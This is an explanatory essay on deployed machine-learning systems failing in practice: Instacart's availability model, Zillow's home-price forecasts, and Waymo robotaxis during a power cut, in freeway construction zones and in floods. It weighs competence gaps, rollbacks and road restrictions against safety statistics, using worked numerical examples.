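By June, the measure had recovered to about 85%. Some of that improvement may have come from stores restocking, and some from the app hiding items that were likely to be missing. According to Instacart's later account, the app lists an item only if its predicted availability is above a threshold, which staff can set separately for different retailers, locations and categories. Staff can raise the threshold for toilet paper without retraining the model, but this also hides packs that are in stock. That seems reasonable as a temporary restriction while the model adapts.

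### Zillow's house purchases

Accounts of why Zillow's house-buying business failed differ on whether the model was to blame. Zillow, a US property website, bought houses to repair and resell, so each offer depended on a forecast of the resale price. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business, after writing down the value of its houses by about $304 million in one quarter. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said house prices had been much less predictable than the company expected. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers who wanted to catch up with a competitor, Opendoor, had raised offers above the software's estimates so that more owners would sell.

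If Barton was right, the market had exposed a competence gap, and an older forecasting model would probably have done no better. If the newspaper was right, much of the loss came from a business rule outside the model, which Zillow could have reversed in a day. Opendoor kept buying houses in the same market, which counts against blaming the market alone, although Opendoor lost heavily the next year when prices fell. The public figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

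Owners' choices can also cause losses without any change in the model. Suppose half of the offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, so the average error is zero. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company overpays by an average of $10,000 for the houses it buys. When the market cools, owners become more eager to take a generous offer and have less reason to consider a poor one. If they now accept 75% of the high offers and 5% of the low ones, the company buys just as many houses but overpays by an average of $17,500. A test on all houses would show no decline, so the company would have to measure the error on the houses it bought.

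### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopping with their hazard lights on, some in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

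Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them in one day during a large power cut. Sometimes a car requests confirmation before it goes. Waymo introduced these checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the cars waiting for a reply added to the traffic jams. Anyone watching could have concluded that the cars couldn't handle a dark light.

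A queue like this can form very suddenly. If 20 staff need 30 seconds for each request, they can answer 2,400 an hour. At 2,300 requests an hour nobody waits long. At 3,000, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after one hour a new request has to wait 15 minutes. (Waymo hasn't published its real figures, or said how many cars got stuck.)

The power cut exposed a competence gap in the system as a whole. Each car could deal with a dark intersection, so testing single intersections would not have revealed the problem. The company would have had to test thousands of intersections at once. An earlier version of the software would have sent the same requests to the same staff.

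Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began an update that alerts the cars to regional power cuts so they can cross more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some checks the company had added for safety.

California has since adopted rules that let emergency officials tell a company to get its fleet out of an area within two minutes. The company must also answer their calls within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

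### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Waymo described these events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. According to the report, the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding some other hazard.

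Waymo stopped freeway trips on 19 May and began updating the software in June. The report says freeway driving started to resume on 25 June, but *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) says rides returned gradually from late July. The company may have driven without passengers in between.

The repair didn't fully work. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

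Rolling back to an earlier version wouldn't have helped in May, because the recall covered every version capable of driverless freeway driving since March 2022.

An earlier Waymo recall also involved cars that did the wrong thing in an uncommon situation, but the cause was a fault that the previous software version didn't have. In autumn 2025, some of the cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this behaviour first appeared with a release dated 20 August. The cars were already programmed to avoid blocking buses, but a new method of predicting what other vehicles would do caused the software to classify the cars as being in the way. Replaying recorded encounters with school buses through both versions should have shown the difference.

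Waymo wrote a correction instead of rolling back the release, perhaps to keep its improvements. The correction reached the last cars on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Police issued 12 citations in the meantime.

### Restricting by road

The DMV's order applied only to California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept operating on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week, and continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Limiting where the cars drive without a specialist is a suitable response to a competence gap.

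A restriction like this only works if the system can recognise where it applies. The map shows which roads are freeways. A rule to avoid only construction zones would have restricted the cars less, but part of the problem was that they failed to recognise those zones. Planned closures can also be mapped, and Waymo had already made operational changes to avoid them, but unplanned closures can't be mapped in advance.

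In May 2026, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because its cars had driven into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). It had recalled its software two weeks earlier because, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Closing only the freeways to the cars wouldn't have been enough, because a flood can cover any kind of road.

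The freeway restriction may also leave out failures to obey police directing traffic, since police do this on city streets too, as they did during the power cut. Days after California's order, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, and that cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

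### What a good safety record leaves open

The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite the earlier repairs. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit. It also said that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes.

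A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the difference varied widely by city, with Waymo's crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco.

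Both sides could be right, because poor performance in a rare situation barely changes an average over all miles. Assume that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, or 270 over the whole distance. Waymo's cars, with 82% fewer, would have about 49. Now assume that one mile in 10,000 is in a closed construction zone, and that the cars are 50 times as dangerous there as an average human driver is on ordinary roads. Those 27,000 miles would add between one and two crashes, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 81.5%, which is too small a change to notice.

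The lack of collisions in the Burlingame closure isn't very reassuring either. If each entry had an even chance of ending in a collision, three cars in a row would still escape one time in eight.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Most of those miles were probably on city streets, since passengers could take freeway trips for only a few months of the period.

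The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on the freeways. Total mileage can't show that, and neither can the 13 closure entries in the spring recall without a count of the closures that the cars handled correctly. The useful figure is the share of closures that the cars get wrong with the current software. If specialists took the cars past 1,000 varied closures and never had to intervene, the failure rate would very likely be below 0.3%. The DMV would still have to decide whether that was low enough, because a fleet that passes thousands of closures a week could enter several even at that rate.
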